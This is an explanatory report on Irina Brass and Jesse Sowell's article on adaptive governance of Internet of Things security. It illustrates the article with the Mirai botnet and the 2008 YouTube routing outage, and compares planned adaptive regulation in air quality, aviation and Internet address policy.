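# Irina Brass and Jesse Sowell on adaptive governance for Internet of Things security risks

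## The article and the security problem it addresses

*Adaptive governance for the Internet of Things* (2021) is an article by Irina Brass and Jesse H. Sowell on how governments should regulate the security of connected devices. It appeared in *Regulation & Governance* (volume 15, issue 4, pages 1092–1110). Brass and Sowell argue that recent rules for these devices lack the feedback needed to keep up with changing risks, and that regulators should therefore plan a channel to the technical communities that handle Internet security day to day. This account is based on the article's abstract and the authors' other writings.

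Brass works on regulation and standards. According to her European University Institute profile, she is an associate professor at University College London (UCL) and wrote her doctorate on the role of standards bodies in radio spectrum policy. From 2017 to 2021 she chaired the Internet of Things committee at BSI, the UK's national standards body, where she helped make standards while writing about their shortcomings.

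Sowell studies the institutions that run the Internet. According to his website, his doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology examined the bodies that manage Internet addresses and routing, the system by which networks learn where to send traffic. He was at Texas A&M University when the article came out and has since joined Brass's department at UCL. In *Research Overview* he describes how, in 2008, Pakistan tried to block YouTube inside its borders, but the routes it used leaked and cut off the site worldwide. Network operators in different countries restored the correct route within three hours. Sowell attributes such repairs, which can look spontaneous from outside, to norms that the operators develop among themselves and keep revising as the network grows.

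### Connected devices and their weak security

The Internet of Things (IoT) consists of everyday and industrial objects that sense, compute and communicate over the Internet. It can include cameras, door locks, fridges, cars and power plants. *Regulating IoT* (Brass, Tanczer and colleagues, 2017) cited a market estimate that 8.4 billion such objects were in use that year, more than the number of people alive.

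Many of these devices are sold with very little protection, largely for economic reasons. Brass and colleagues point out that better security raises a maker's costs and can shorten battery life, and they treat the result as a market failure that could require regulation. The UK Government's *Secure by Design* (2018), a review of consumer devices, also cites the pressure to release products quickly. It found that buyers struggle to tell good security from bad and rarely put it ahead of other features. A maker who spends more on security therefore has trouble earning the money back.

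The security problem continues after the sale because most connected products outlive their security updates, as Brass, Pothong and Hasham observe in *Navigating and Informing the IoT Standards Landscape*, a guide for small firms. A domestic appliance may last five to ten years, but supporting its software can stop making commercial sense much earlier. Manufacturers could tell customers at the point of sale how long support will last, but Brass and her colleagues warn that buyers might avoid products that carry this information unless every manufacturer has to provide it.

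Brass and Sowell analyse two harms from insecure devices, one to consumers and one to the Internet's infrastructure. The UK Government had divided the problem in much the same way. An intruder can harm consumers by recording a family through a camera or microphone, switching off the heating in winter or opening a smart lock. Some connected toys had already left children's voice recordings open to the public.

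The harm to infrastructure, by contrast, falls mostly on third parties. In a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, an attacker who controls many devices makes them all send traffic to one target until it slows down or fails. Each device may keep working for its owner, and its maker is unlikely to bear the immediate cost. Better-informed shoppers would reduce the first harm somewhat but would do much less about the second, since even a careful buyer has little reason to pay to protect a stranger's website.

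### Mirai: how a cheap camera harms a stranger

The abstract mentions no particular attack. This report uses the Mirai botnet of 2016, a network of hijacked machines under one controller, as an illustration because researchers measured it closely. In *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, Antonakakis, April and colleagues (2017) reconstructed seven months of Mirai's growth.

Mirai spread by a simple method. An infected device probed more or less random Internet addresses for machines that accepted remote logins through Telnet, an old protocol. When one answered, the malware tried ten pairs of usernames and passwords from a built-in list of 62, many of them factory defaults. If a pair worked, the device sent the address and login to a server. A separate program then logged in, identified the type of system and installed the matching version of the malware. The newly infected device closed the entry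 points Mirai had used, killed rival malware, began scanning for other vulnerable devices and waited for commands.

The Mirai botnet's first scan came from a single address on 1 August 2016. Mirai infected about 11,000 machines within ten minutes of the botnet's emergence and 64,500 within 20 hours. The botnet stayed at 200,000 to 300,000 machines during September and peaked at 600,000 at the end of November. Most of the devices the researchers could identify were security cameras, video recorders and home routers. The infected machines were weak. Most scanned at an estimated rate of under 250 bytes a second, which the researchers treat as a lower bound, compared with 1.5 megabytes a second for the earlier Slammer worm.

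On 21 September 2016 the compromised devices hit Krebs on Security, a journalist's blog, with 623 gigabits of traffic per second, about 35 times the average attack on that site. A month later they attacked Dyn, a company that ran part of the domain name system, the directory that turns a website's name into a numerical address. Users had trouble reaching Amazon, Netflix, PayPal, Reddit and Twitter, although nobody had broken into any of those companies. Antonakakis and colleagues think that Dyn may have been incidental and that the attacker was probably after gaming services, because several of the targeted addresses served Sony's PlayStation network.

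A person in one country can buy a cheap camera that someone else uses in an attack over a gaming dispute, leaving a third person elsewhere unable to make a payment. Any single regulator would find this hard to address because the infected devices and their targets are spread across countries. Brazil, Colombia and Vietnam held 41.5% of the infected devices at the time of the Krebs attack, while half of Mirai's targets were in the United States. Warning the owners was hardly practical either, because no public information shows who owns such devices and makers had no established way to reach customers.

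### Known risks and growing uncertainties

In the abstract, Brass and Sowell describe the IoT as a system that combines well-known cybersecurity risks with uncertainties that arise as adoption increases and the system evolves. A risk here is a known kind of harm whose likelihood can be estimated, while uncertainty means that the harms or their likelihoods are not yet known.

Mirai contained some of each, in unequal parts. Its first wave was a known risk. Earlier malware had already exploited default passwords, and Antonakakis and colleagues attribute Mirai's rise mainly to the absence of security practices that the computer industry had learned over two decades. A simple, fixed rule against shared default passwords would have removed much of the vulnerability Mirai exploited. This somewhat weakens Mirai as an argument for adaptive regulation, since regulators could have written that rule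 without any new channel of information.

Mirai's later development was harder to foresee. Someone released its source code on 30 September 2016, and competing groups began to alter it. Between early November and the end of February, the researchers observed 48 new sets of usernames and passwords. In late November, one variant stopped relying on passwords and attacked a flaw in the system telephone companies use to manage home routers remotely. Attacks on that flaw brought infections to their peak of 600,000 and caused an outage at Deutsche Telekom. Reaper appeared a year later. The UK Government describes it as an evolution of Mirai that used publicly available exploits for known software flaws. A password rule would not have protected devices against either method.

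Adoption adds another kind of uncertainty because devices depend on one another. Brass and colleagues give the example of a security camera that customers want to connect to their smart-home platform. The maker can secure the camera but cannot guarantee the platform's security, and one compromised device can expose the rest. In their guide, they ask that risk assessment standards cover both known risks and uncertainty about future ones. Future risks are harder to cover, because a standard can list only the weaknesses already found, and adding others requires some way to report them as they are discovered.

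### Rules and standards from 2017 to 2020

In 2017 Brass and three colleagues found that the European Union and the United States both favoured a light touch. Officials promoted "security by design", the principle that makers should build protection in from the start, but did not make it binding. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation was about to impose a duty of data protection by design, but it was unclear whether that duty would cover the security of devices. American agencies issued voluntary guidance. Brass and her colleagues wanted governments to help public and private bodies respond "in an adaptive manner", partly by making it simpler for firms and agencies to exchange information. This was an early form of Brass and Sowell's 2021 proposal, though it involved firms rather than the communities that Sowell studies.

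Two reviews for the UK government in the same year gave more detail. In *Summary literature review of industry recommendations and international developments on IoT security*, Tanczer, Blythe and colleagues, including Brass, reported that industry generally preferred self-regulation, while some independent security researchers wanted binding law. They described standards as highly fragmented but noted signs of agreement on a core of technical and organisational requirements.

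Brass, Tanczer and colleagues (2018), in *Standardising a Moving Target*, then examined IoT security standards. They found that the standards were developing in a fragmented manner and that industry associations had initiated most of them, as *de facto* standards with no formal standards body behind them. It was hard to set one baseline for uses as different as toys and factories, and hard to monitor whether anyone adopted the standards, how they applied them and whether they worked. The monitoring problem matters more for the later article, because nobody can tell when a standard has stopped working if its effects can't be observed.

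Some consolidation followed. The UK published the *Code of Practice for Consumer IoT Security* in October 2018, with thirteen guidelines for industry, and in February 2019 the European standards body ETSI issued a technical specification that built on it. The volume of advice remained a problem. For the UK Government's *Mapping of IoT security recommendations, guidance and standards*, reviewers compared the code with around 100 documents from nearly 50 organisations. According to *Systematic Analysis and Comparison* (2022), these documents appeared to have received little analysis, so hardly anyone seems to have studied whether the advice was usable.

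The UK government had also promised to review progress during 2018 and to make its guidelines compulsory if the market did not act quickly. This review would provide feedback mainly on whether firms were following the guidelines, rather than on whether the guidelines still matched the attacks. Small firms wanted the second kind of information too, and at a BSI workshop in July 2018 they asked for live repositories of IoT vulnerabilities. Brass and colleagues suggested that standards bodies could set these up as part of providing "more adaptive IoT standards".

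### The argument in outline

Against this background, the reasoning in Brass and Sowell's abstract comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. The security risks of the IoT change. Alongside familiar dangers, new uncertainties arise as more people adopt the devices and the system evolves.
2. Recent regulation has begun to address these risks but has crucial deficiencies, above all in the feedback it needs to keep pace with them.
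3. The communities that manage day-to-day Internet security hold operational knowledge, and have means of mitigation, that can supply what is missing.
4. Regulators should therefore plan, when they design a system of rules, for an interface through which they and these communities share knowledge.

The first premise is the safest, as Mirai's variants show. Brass's earlier work supports the second well, at least for the standards of 2017 to 2019. The Mirai study offers evidence for the third, though the researchers did not set out to collect it. Nearly everything they learned about the botnet came from people who run or protect networks. Merit Network, a network operator, watched 4.7 million unused addresses for Mirai's probes, and Akamai, Google and Dyn supplied records of the attacks. Operators may also have done much of the cleanup. Infections on Telefónica Colombia's network fell by 98.5%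 between September 2016 and February 2017, which the researchers took as a sign that the company may have acted, and Deutsche Telekom patched its routers soon after the November attack.

The conclusion follows only if we also assume that such knowledge will not reach regulators well enough unless somebody plans for it. The Mirai study is a partial counterexample, since its findings were published for anyone to read. But it came out in August 2017, about a year after the first infections and ten months after the attack on Dyn.

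Brass and Sowell's model is meant to combine the benefits of centralised risk regulation with the knowledge and capabilities of the operational communities. It keeps the central regulator, and they propose neither replacing rigid rules with flexible ones nor leaving security to the engineers. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *The Resilience Approach to Cybersecurity Policy in the Internet of Things Ecosystem* starts from a similar observation, that IoT security keeps changing, but concludes that top-down legislation will probably be ineffective. Brass and Sowell see the same change as a reason to improve what the regulator can learn.

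Brass and Sowell draw on work about "planned adaptive regulation", in which a regulator commits in advance to re-examine a rule and to gather new evidence for that review. They do not focus on the choice of instrument, and such a commitment can accompany strict rules as well as loose ones. A flat ban on default passwords, for example, would fit the model. It could stand unchanged for years, provided that the regulator heard from network operators when attackers switched to another method.

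## Rules designed to be revised as evidence arrives

In *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) named this approach "planned adaptation". Under their definition, it requires both a prior commitment to re-evaluate a policy from scratch and a systematic effort to gather new facts for that review.

Both conditions address the tendency of rules to become outdated. Regulators base a rule on assumptions about its benefits and costs, and then the science, the technology and the price of compliance change. Often nobody revisits the assumptions until a visible disaster or a political attack forces a review. McCray and colleagues add that researchers and their funders have little reason to keep studying a decision that everyone treats as final, and that expecting a review gives them one.

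The definition requires both learning and change because agencies can do one without the other. In *Lessons of the Past*, a set of conference slides, Oye (2016) gives the example of the US Department of Transportation, which shelved 70 regulations with no sign that it had first gathered evidence on their effects. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety agency, did produce a series of reports on what its past rules had achieved, but the staff McCray and colleagues interviewed knew of no case in which the agency had used a report to adjust a rule.

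A sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date unless legislators renew it, also meets only the first condition. It forces a decision without producing new evidence. Granger Morgan of Carnegie Mellon University recommended such clauses at a 2016 conference in London on planned adaptive regulation, but said they also need a push for research. The International Risk Governance Council (IRGC), which organised the conference, reported his remarks in *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2016).

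### A survey of 32 American initiatives

McCray and colleagues wanted to know how often US agencies reopen their rules. Presidents Carter, Reagan, George H. W. Bush and Clinton had all told agencies to do so, but only Bush's 90-day review of 1992 left a public account of the results. The researchers drew 11 candidates from a summary of that review, which covered nearly 40 agencies. They found 12 more by asking administrative lawyers, agency officials and others, and added nine government-wide initiatives, for a total of 32.

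The researchers first checked whether each initiative had happened and whether it dealt with the substance of rules rather than minor reporting requirements. Over half failed this test. Six of these were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and the researchers could not confirm that any agency had kept them. They also could not confirm that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had carried out its plan to ask the public regularly for the "worst three" of its rules.

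The researchers then applied their two conditions to the remainder, and five programmes qualified:

- the national air-quality standards
- aircraft safety
- the monitoring of medicines after approval
- nutrient recommendations for people
- nutrient requirements for animals

They describe the medicines programme as weak, since it relied on busy doctors to suspect their own prescriptions and report them.

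The figure of five out of 32 can't be used to estimate how common planned adaptation is, because the researchers started from programmes that already had some reputation for reviewing rules. They found many of these by asking around, so they could easily have missed an obscure agency that revises its rules, and they say further investigation may reveal more. They also looked almost entirely at the United States. Most importantly, they did not compare the five programmes with similar ones that lacked planned reviews, so the survey shows that planned adaptation is feasible but not whether it leads to better rules.

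Classifying the programmes also depended on judgement. Oye's slides summarise the same survey but list only four programmes as meeting the full definition. His four include a review of radiation effects and omit aviation and medicines, although he calls aviation safety exemplary elsewhere in the slides. Only the air-quality standards and the two nutrition programmes appear on both lists.

### Air-particle standards: a review every five years

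McCray and colleagues call the air-quality programme probably the most fully developed example. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits the concentration of six pollutants in outdoor air, and since 1977 the law has required it to review those limits every five years. EPA scientists first summarise the research on a pollutant's health effects. An independent panel, the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee, checks their work. EPA's policy officials then consider whether the limit should change, and the head of the agency, the Administrator, decides. The Administrator must explain any important departure from the committee's advice.

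Congress also met the second half of the definition by funding research on particulate matter, the fine dust and soot that people breathe in. It gave EPA more money than the agency had requested, and a ten-year programme guided by the National Academy of Sciences produced studies for the coming reviews. The evidence changed both what the agency measured and how much it allowed. Early rules dealt with visible smoke. When studies linked illness more strongly to smaller particles, EPA moved to particles under 10 micrometres across and later to those under 2.5, known as PM2.5.

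Federal budget officials attributed about three-quarters of the benefits of US regulation to Clean Air Act rules, and one analyst attributed 90% of that share to particle control. Particle control would then account for roughly two-thirds of the total, though McCray and colleagues stress how uncertain such calculations are.

Even so, EPA repeatedly missed the five-year deadline and began several reviews only after opponents sued. Morgan also thought less of the research effort than McCray and colleagues did. At the 2016 conference, he named air quality as a case where the push for new research was still the weaker part of the system.

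The programme has faced harder tests since 2020. In December 2020 EPA completed a scheduled review and kept the annual PM2.5 limit at 12 micrograms per cubic metre. The science committee had split, and the Administrator sided with the members who thought the evidence too uncertain to justify a cut. After the change of president in 2021, EPA identified newer studies and added a supplement to its scientific assessment rather than redoing it all. This time the committee unanimously found that 12 was too high. Most members favoured a limit between 8 and 10, and EPA chose 9 in March 2024.

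Industry groups and 25 Republican-led states challenged the new limit in court. In November 2025, after another change of president, EPA asked the judges to strike the limit down. It argued that it had tightened the standard without "the rigorous stepwise process that Congress requires" (quoted in Mitchell Williams, *Clean Air Act US Court of Appeals Addresses EPA Motion for Vacatur*). Vargas (2026), in *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA's 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard*, sees the request as part of a wider pattern in which the administration asks courts to cancel rules it inherited, avoiding the public procedure for repealing them.

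The appeals court refused on 26 June 2026. In *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026), the D.C. Circuit described the five-year review as an "action-forcing device" that stops standards falling too far behind the science. The five-year schedule is a minimum, and EPA may revise a limit sooner without a full review, because requiring one each time would prevent a prompt response to new findings. The law firm Bracewell (2026) points out that the ruling may also make it easier for the present EPA to reopen the standard, so the agency could use the same flexibility to loosen it.

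The limit of 9 therefore stands, but its enforcement has lagged. EPA had until February 2026 to name the areas that breach it. In July a district court gave the agency until 6 February 2027, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Court Orders EPA to Implement National Soot Standard* (2026), a press release from a group that supports the limit. Jones (2026), in *PM2.5 violations after D.C. Circuit ruling*, reported in mid-November that EPA had not yet named the areas.

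A commitment to review evidence does not determine how officials will weigh it. The scheduled review left the limit unchanged, and an unscheduled review under a different president lowered it. But the procedure left a scientific record that a court could check, and EPA could not drop the rule merely by changing its mind.

### Air safety: an investigator on standby

In aviation, reviews follow accidents instead of a fixed cycle. The FAA certifies aircraft as safe, and the separate National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents. The NTSB quickly sends out "go-teams" after every civil aviation accident and recommends changes for the FAA and others to make. McCray and colleagues see this as planned because the investigators, their skills and their budget are in place before anyone knows when the next accident will come or what it will reveal.

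The NTSB also studies near misses and keeps a database to find patterns that no single crash would show. By the time of the survey it had issued well over 10,000 recommendations across all forms of transport, and the responsible authorities had carried out more than 80% of them, which is good evidence that its findings lead to changes in the rules. The NTSB can only recommend, and the authorities had declined or not yet acted on the rest. The prior commitment to reconsider rules is looser in aviation than in air quality, which may be why aviation is missing from Oye's stricter count.

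Congress separated the NTSB from the Department of Transportation, which also contains the FAA, in 1975 in response to a scandal over DC-10 cargo doors. Doors on some of the airliners had failed in flight in 1974, and critics accused the manufacturer, the FAA and the White House of having resisted the board's recommendations on the problem. FAA staff may still help with an investigation, but they take no part in deciding the probable cause.

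McCray and colleagues found a similar division in all five of their programmes, with one group assessing the evidence and another deciding whether to change the rule. The roles are separate because officials who wrote a rule, or who must defend it in public, have an interest in the findings. A more independent assessor has less to lose by reporting that the rule has failed. The National Academy of Sciences or its research council plays some part in four of the five programmes, and sponsors of its studies can neither choose the panel nor approve the draft report.

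Oye contrasts aviation with the US space agency, NASA. After losing the shuttle Challenger in 1986, NASA repaired the faulty seal but rejected the National Academy's advice to build continual testing and experiment into how it managed risk. It lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003. Oye leaves open whether following the advice would have prevented the second loss.

### What Sowell's model adds

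In *A Conceptual Model of Planned Adaptation*, a chapter in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, Sowell (2019) focuses on the organisations that have to revise policies. He borrows the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's distinction between primary rules, which tell people what they may and may not do, and secondary rules, which set out how to recognise a valid primary rule, change it and judge whether someone has broken it. A ban on shared default passwords would be a primary rule, while a duty to review each year whether the ban still works, with the power to amend it, would be secondary. Sowell argues that much work on adaptive policy concentrates on primary rules, but that planned adaptation depends on secondary rules and the staff and money to use them.

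Sowell compares four cases: two from the 2010 survey, plus Dutch flood defence and the system that hands out Internet addresses. They differ mainly in what triggers a review, how fast events move, and how much the people who assess the evidence overlap with those who write the rules.

| Case in Sowell's chapter | What starts a review | Timescale | Who assesses the evidence | Overlap with rule-makers |
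|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air particles | A date in the calendar | 4–7 years | Government and researchers | Loose |
| Dutch flood defence | A date in the calendar | 6 and 12 years | Government and researchers | Loose |
| US air safety | An accident | 1–6 months | A separate government body | Loose |
| Internet addresses | A complaint from affected users | 6–18 months | Industry experts | Tight |

The Dutch case shows how a country can move from reaction to planning. After floods in 1916, the national water authority concluded that such flooding could not happen again. Johan van Veen, one of its engineers, challenged this in 1938. His work led to plans for higher dikes, but they came too late for the flood of 1953, which drowned 1,836 people. The Netherlands then spent decades strengthening its defences. Sowell calls that effort *ad hoc* because there was no system for updating the engineering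 standards. A 1995 law required a review every five years.

The Internet address case is the most unusual, and it complicates the advice to separate assessors from rule-makers. Five non-profit registries distribute the numerical addresses that identify devices on the Internet, and the network engineers who depend on those addresses propose, assess and agree on the policy. Sowell thinks this works partly because the subject is narrow and the people affected are also the experts. The registries have mostly avoided conventional politics. Regulators of consumer devices have few of these advantages.

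Sowell warns that rules which change too often can do more harm than good, and asks whether fast-moving events do little enough damage to wait for a scheduled review. Botnets probably do too much damage to wait. Mirai's variants adopted a new method of attack within four months, which a five-year review cycle would have missed entirely. For connected devices, an investigator on standby therefore looks like the better precedent, perhaps with a slower review of the basic rules behind it.

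Sowell calls his four cases a "convenience sample" and presents the model as a first step toward a theory. Because he chose successful programmes and took two of them from the earlier survey, the chapter does not independently test whether planned adaptation works.

### Why firms and agencies resist revision

A company that has built a plant to meet one limit doesn't want a different limit five years later. McCray and colleagues suspect that many firms would prefer a badly conceived rule to a changing one. Oye told the 2016 conference that existing rules also suit the firms that have survived under them, and that firms expect any revision to make the rules stricter. The air-quality reviews offer some reassurance here, because they relaxed some standards and tightened others.

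The usual reply is that planning makes change more predictable. IRGC accepts that stable rules encourage investment and concludes that regulators should settle in advance how a rule may change. Sowell likewise regards the calendar review as the most stable form of adaptation, because everyone can prepare for it and the standard stays fixed between reviews. This reply is incomplete. Firms can learn from a timetable when a rule may change, but not in which direction, and the PM2.5 limit shows that even the timetable can be disrupted. Within six years EPA confirmed the limit, cut it by a quarter and then withdrew its support for the cut. But rules without planned reviews also change, often after a disaster and without warning.

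Regulators also worry about their authority. They find it harder to enforce a rule that may soon be relaxed, and changing a rule can look like weakness or giving in to pressure. Oye adds that officials do not want to undermine the case for rules they fought hard to win. Announcing the review at the outset should help, because the agency is then revising the rule as promised, and an independent assessor can provide a reason for the change that does not come from the agency. The particle dispute suggests that these steps offer only partial protection. The science committee agreed unanimously that the limit should be lowered, yet EPA's position still shifted with each change of president.

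Reviews also cost money. Some officials told McCray and colleagues that their budgets barely covered new rules and that they could not afford to re-examine old ones. The researchers suggest reserving the method for policies where the facts are very uncertain or the stakes very high. That is sensible, but the remaining reviews would still need funding. The nutrition panel once updated its recommendations for people about every five years. It lost its core funding in 1995, and by 2008 it needed nine government agencies to pay for a single review of vitamin D and calcium.

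Agencies hardly ever adopt planned adaptation without outside pressure. Congress imposed the air-quality reviews and made the NTSB independent, and the pressure to strengthen drug monitoring also came from outside the regulator. Firms and campaigners spend heavily on fighting new rules in court but rarely press for a systematic review of old ones, possibly because firms value stability and campaigners fear having to repeat the same disputes against richer opponents. Legislators would therefore probably have to write Brass and Sowell's feedback channel into the law that creates a device regulator.

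## Connecting regulators with the people who run Internet security

Such a channel is useful only if it connects the regulator with people who know things the regulator doesn't. Brass and Sowell look for these people in the "epistemic communities that manage day-to-day Internet security". The political scientist Peter Haas defined an epistemic community in 1992 as a network of experts who share principles, beliefs about cause and effect, and tests for deciding whether a claim is valid. Their authority comes largely from advising governments.

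In *The Practices and Politics of Cybersecurity Expertise*, a roundtable by Slayton, Muller and colleagues (2024), Sowell describes an operational variety of Haas's epistemic community. Its members run or protect the Internet. They share beliefs and tests of validity, as Haas's experts do, but their authority comes from applying what they know to a working system. If they manage it badly, they lose credibility with one another and with outsiders. Sowell draws on the communities' records, observation and interviews with participants in all five Internet registry regions.

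Brass and Sowell therefore ask operational communities to take on a role closer to that of Haas's experts, who inform governments. Some operators still don't want any such role.

### The 2008 YouTube outage

The outage that began in Pakistan shows what operators can do without a regulator. Each network announces the blocks of addresses it can reach, and where two announcements overlap, routers follow the one for the smaller block. YouTube was announcing a block of 1,024 addresses when, at 18:47 UTC on 24 February 2008, Pakistan Telecom announced 256 of them as its own. PCCW Global, which connected Pakistan Telecom to the rest of the Internet, passed the announcement on, and within about two minutes YouTube's traffic was going to Pakistan.

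*YouTube Hijacking*, a reconstruction by RIPE NCC, the registry for Europe and the Middle East, gives the times of the repair. YouTube responded after 80 minutes by announcing the same 256 addresses, which won back part of the traffic. Eleven minutes later it announced them again as two halves, so that any router receiving the smaller blocks would prefer YouTube's route. PCCW Global withdrew the false route at 21:01. Sowell says the repair took three hours, but by this record it took two hours and 14 minutes.

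Operators also checked the account in public. Five days after the outage, Ulevitch (2008) posted *RIPE NCC publishes case study of hijack* to a North American operators' mailing list. He wrote that none of the companies selling YouTube its connections seemed to have accepted YouTube's first counter-announcement, and warned that strict filters can interfere with repairs.

The episode supports Brass and Sowell's premise that operators have both the knowledge and the means to mitigate threats. It also shows a weakness in how operators prevent them. RIPE NCC notes that operators could have stopped the false route from spreading by configuring their routers properly, but they were quicker to repair the damage than to persuade one another to take this precaution. Insecure devices are harder to deal with, because no one can withdraw several hundred thousand cameras the way one company can withdraw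 a false route.

### How operators reach rough consensus

Operators need a way to agree on norms without a government to impose them. Sowell traces their method, rough consensus, to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the Internet's technical standards. In 1992 one of its committees proposed replacing Internet addresses with those of a rival system, without first seeking the members' agreement. The members revolted over both the technology and the procedure. At their meeting later that year, the engineer David Clark said that they rejected "kings, presidents, and voting" and believed in "rough consensus and running code".

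As Sowell's essay describes it, the process works like this:

1. A participant proposes a new rule or a change, either at a meeting or on a public mailing list.
2. The others must address the proposal, whether it comes from a multinational or a small network.
3. Anyone who objects must give a reason based on knowledge of the system, established good practice or evidence that the community accepts. Nobody can simply vote no.
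4. If the objection is sound, participants revise the proposal to deal with it and open the new version to further criticism. If the objector cannot justify it, they dismiss it.
5. This continues until participants have dealt with every objection and most of them support the result, which then goes into the written standard or policy.

Some proposals stay under discussion for years, and others lapse without a decision. The registries' staff run the process and protect its integrity, but the community makes the rules.

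People and firms gain authority by making contributions that their peers find useful. They lose it by repeatedly raising objections they can't support or by trying to get around the process. Peers are somewhat more patient with someone who has a strong record, but they still reject bad arguments. Several participants told Sowell that they accept decisions that go against them because their peers heard and evaluated their ideas. But interviews with active participants may make the process look fairer than it is, since people who gave up on it are harder to find.

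This process is useful to a regulator because an operators' recommendation has already survived criticism from people who would have to live with it. That is true of rules about Internet addresses, but the costs of a rule for Internet-connected doorbells would fall mostly on people other than the operators.

### What has to pass through the interface

Brass and Sowell's abstract does not specify a design for the knowledge-sharing interface between regulators and operators. The history of the Mirai botnet and the powers in current device law suggest roughly how regulators and operators would divide the work.

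| | Operational communities | Regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Knows | Which devices are attacking, how the attack spreads, which countermeasures work | What the rules require, which products comply, what compliance costs |
| Can do alone | Filter traffic, warn other networks, help shut down the attackers' servers | Demand documents, order a fix or recall, fine manufacturers, propose new rules |
| Cannot do alone | Force a manufacturer to repair its products | Watch attacks develop across many networks |
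| Must pass on | Evidence of new methods and of whether existing rules still stop them | What evidence it needs, what it decided and why |

An invented example shows how the exchange could lead to a revised rule. A video doorbell has a unique password, as the law requires, but its maker has left a maintenance service open to the Internet. Attackers find the service and use the doorbells to flood a website with traffic. Operators in three countries notice the flood, compare samples, identify the model and filter the traffic. The attack stops within days, but the flaw remains in every doorbell, including those not yet sold.

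The operators send the regulator the device model, an estimate of how many are infected and a description of how attackers get in. The regulator orders the maker to issue an update. That fixes only one product, so the regulator also asks whether other makers have left similar services open, and the operators' scans find dozens of models with the same problem. Independent experts check the evidence, manufacturers comment on the cost, and the regulator adds a rule requiring devices to ship with unnecessary services closed. A year later the operators count the exposed devices again. If the number hasn't fallen, the regulator has grounds to change the rule or its enforcement.

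The last part of the example is the hardest to achieve. Operators have their own reasons to stop an attack, but little reason to measure a rule's effects a year later unless someone asks and pays them to.

### Polycentric governance and the case against uniform rules

This arrangement resembles polycentric governance, in which several partly independent centres make decisions. In the *Hastings Law Journal*, Shackelford and Bradner compare IoT governance in the European Union and the United States and argue for a polycentric approach. Brass and Sowell's abstract does not use the term, but their model fits the definition in that operators keep their own rules and powers. However, the model also includes a central framework of risk regulation and a planned link to operators, neither of which polycentric governance requires.

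The Center for Growth and Opportunity prefers the version with less central control. It argues that uniform rules suit the IoT badly because they direct effort towards compliance and away from new threats. It gives the example of nuclear power, where new safety requirements after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island are thought to have drawn staff away from routine inspections, which may have contributed to an accident at the Indian Point plant a year later. Requirements can also give people a false sense of security. The Center would rely instead on peer-to-peer governance, non-binding standards and networks of organisations that work alongside government. R Street's *Policy study* similarly asks governments to let security standards develop spontaneously before imposing any.

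Manufacturers, however, gain little by voluntarily protecting strangers from their products. David Rogers wrote the UK's 2018 code of practice, which asked manufacturers to give people a way to report security flaws. In *The teeth of the UK's IoT security legislation* (2023), he reports that only 27% of IoT manufacturers provided one. Rogers also disputes the idea that uniform rules soon go out of date. He argues that a ban on default passwords makes as much sense in 2030 as in 2016 because it specifies an outcome and leaves the method open.

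His argument weakens the Center's case, but it also narrows Brass and Sowell's. Regulators need little feedback to keep the most basic rules valid, but they need more for detailed technical standards and for attack methods that no rule yet covers.

### Objections to relying on operators

Outsiders find operational communities hard to join. Registries have invited officials into the consensus process, but most officials lack the technical knowledge and practical experience to take part. Sowell reports that many policymakers find the process frustrating, and that at worst it can seem protectionist. An interface avoids part of this problem because regulators can question operators without becoming operators. RIPE NCC already holds round tables with governments, and the Asia-Pacific registry has a group for public-sector matters. Sowell considers these links tenuous because they are informal,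 which supports the case for planning them.

Operational communities also do not answer to voters, although their decisions can have political effects. In March 2022, Ukraine asked the bodies that coordinate Internet addresses and names to effectively disconnect Russia. They declined. The board of one of them, RIPE NCC, had just resolved that wars and political disputes should not affect the means to communicate. Members of these communities insist that they make policy only for Internet resources, but a decision to keep a country connected during a war matters to people outside the industry.

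The best reply is that operators would supply evidence and the regulator, which answers to a government, would make the rule. Sowell thinks operators could act as "honest brokers" in this way, but in his *Research Overview* he warns that past agreement between operators and the public does not guarantee future agreement. Operators would still have some influence over the decision because they would select the evidence, so the regulator would need to publish what they told it wherever security allows.

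Capture by firms is a more serious worry. The Internet consists largely of private networks, and their owners would often prefer device makers to pay for cleaning up infections. Rough consensus offers some protection, since a large company's proposal has to meet the same tests as anyone else's and participants can reject one that unduly favours a particular group of operators. But this mainly protects operators from one another and does little for manufacturers or consumers who don't take part. Separating the assessment of evidence from rule-making would help more, provided manufacturers and independent researchers could challenge the operators' findings.

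Another difficulty is that a report of an unrepaired flaw is valuable to an attacker, and the more people receive it, the more likely it is to leak. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 law on products with digital elements, requires officials to share information about unrepaired flaws under strict security protocols and only with those who need it. National response teams may also delay passing on a report in exceptional circumstances. The European Commission adopted more detailed conditions for such delays in December 2025, according to the *Frequently Asked Questions* published by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. A regulator rarely needs the working details of an attack to see that a rule has failed, so general information could often be enough. Delays would still slow the feedback, and the Commission must report on their effect by September 2028.

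### Whether later law supplies the feedback

The UK and the EU have both passed binding rules since Brass and Sowell wrote, the UK first. Parliament passed the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act in December 2022, and its security requirements took effect on 29 April 2024. Passwords must be unique to each device or set by the user. Manufacturers must publish a contact for reporting security problems, acknowledge reports and give status updates until they resolve the issue. They must also state the minimum period for which a product will receive security updates, and may not shorten it later.

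None of these three duties tells the regulator how attacks are changing, because researchers report the flaws they find to the manufacturer. The law firm CMS notes that the Office for Product Safety and Standards handles device security for the science and technology department. Ministers can change the technical requirements through secondary legislation, which Rogers values because it avoids the need for a new Act. This makes the requirements easier to revise but does not provide evidence for revising them.

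The changes so far have had other purposes. Amending regulations, available on vLex, let manufacturers use Singapore's cybersecurity label to show compliance. This affects how firms prove that they meet the rules, rather than which attacks the rules should stop. CMS reports that in March 2026 the government also proposed considering cybersecurity when deciding whether a product is safe.

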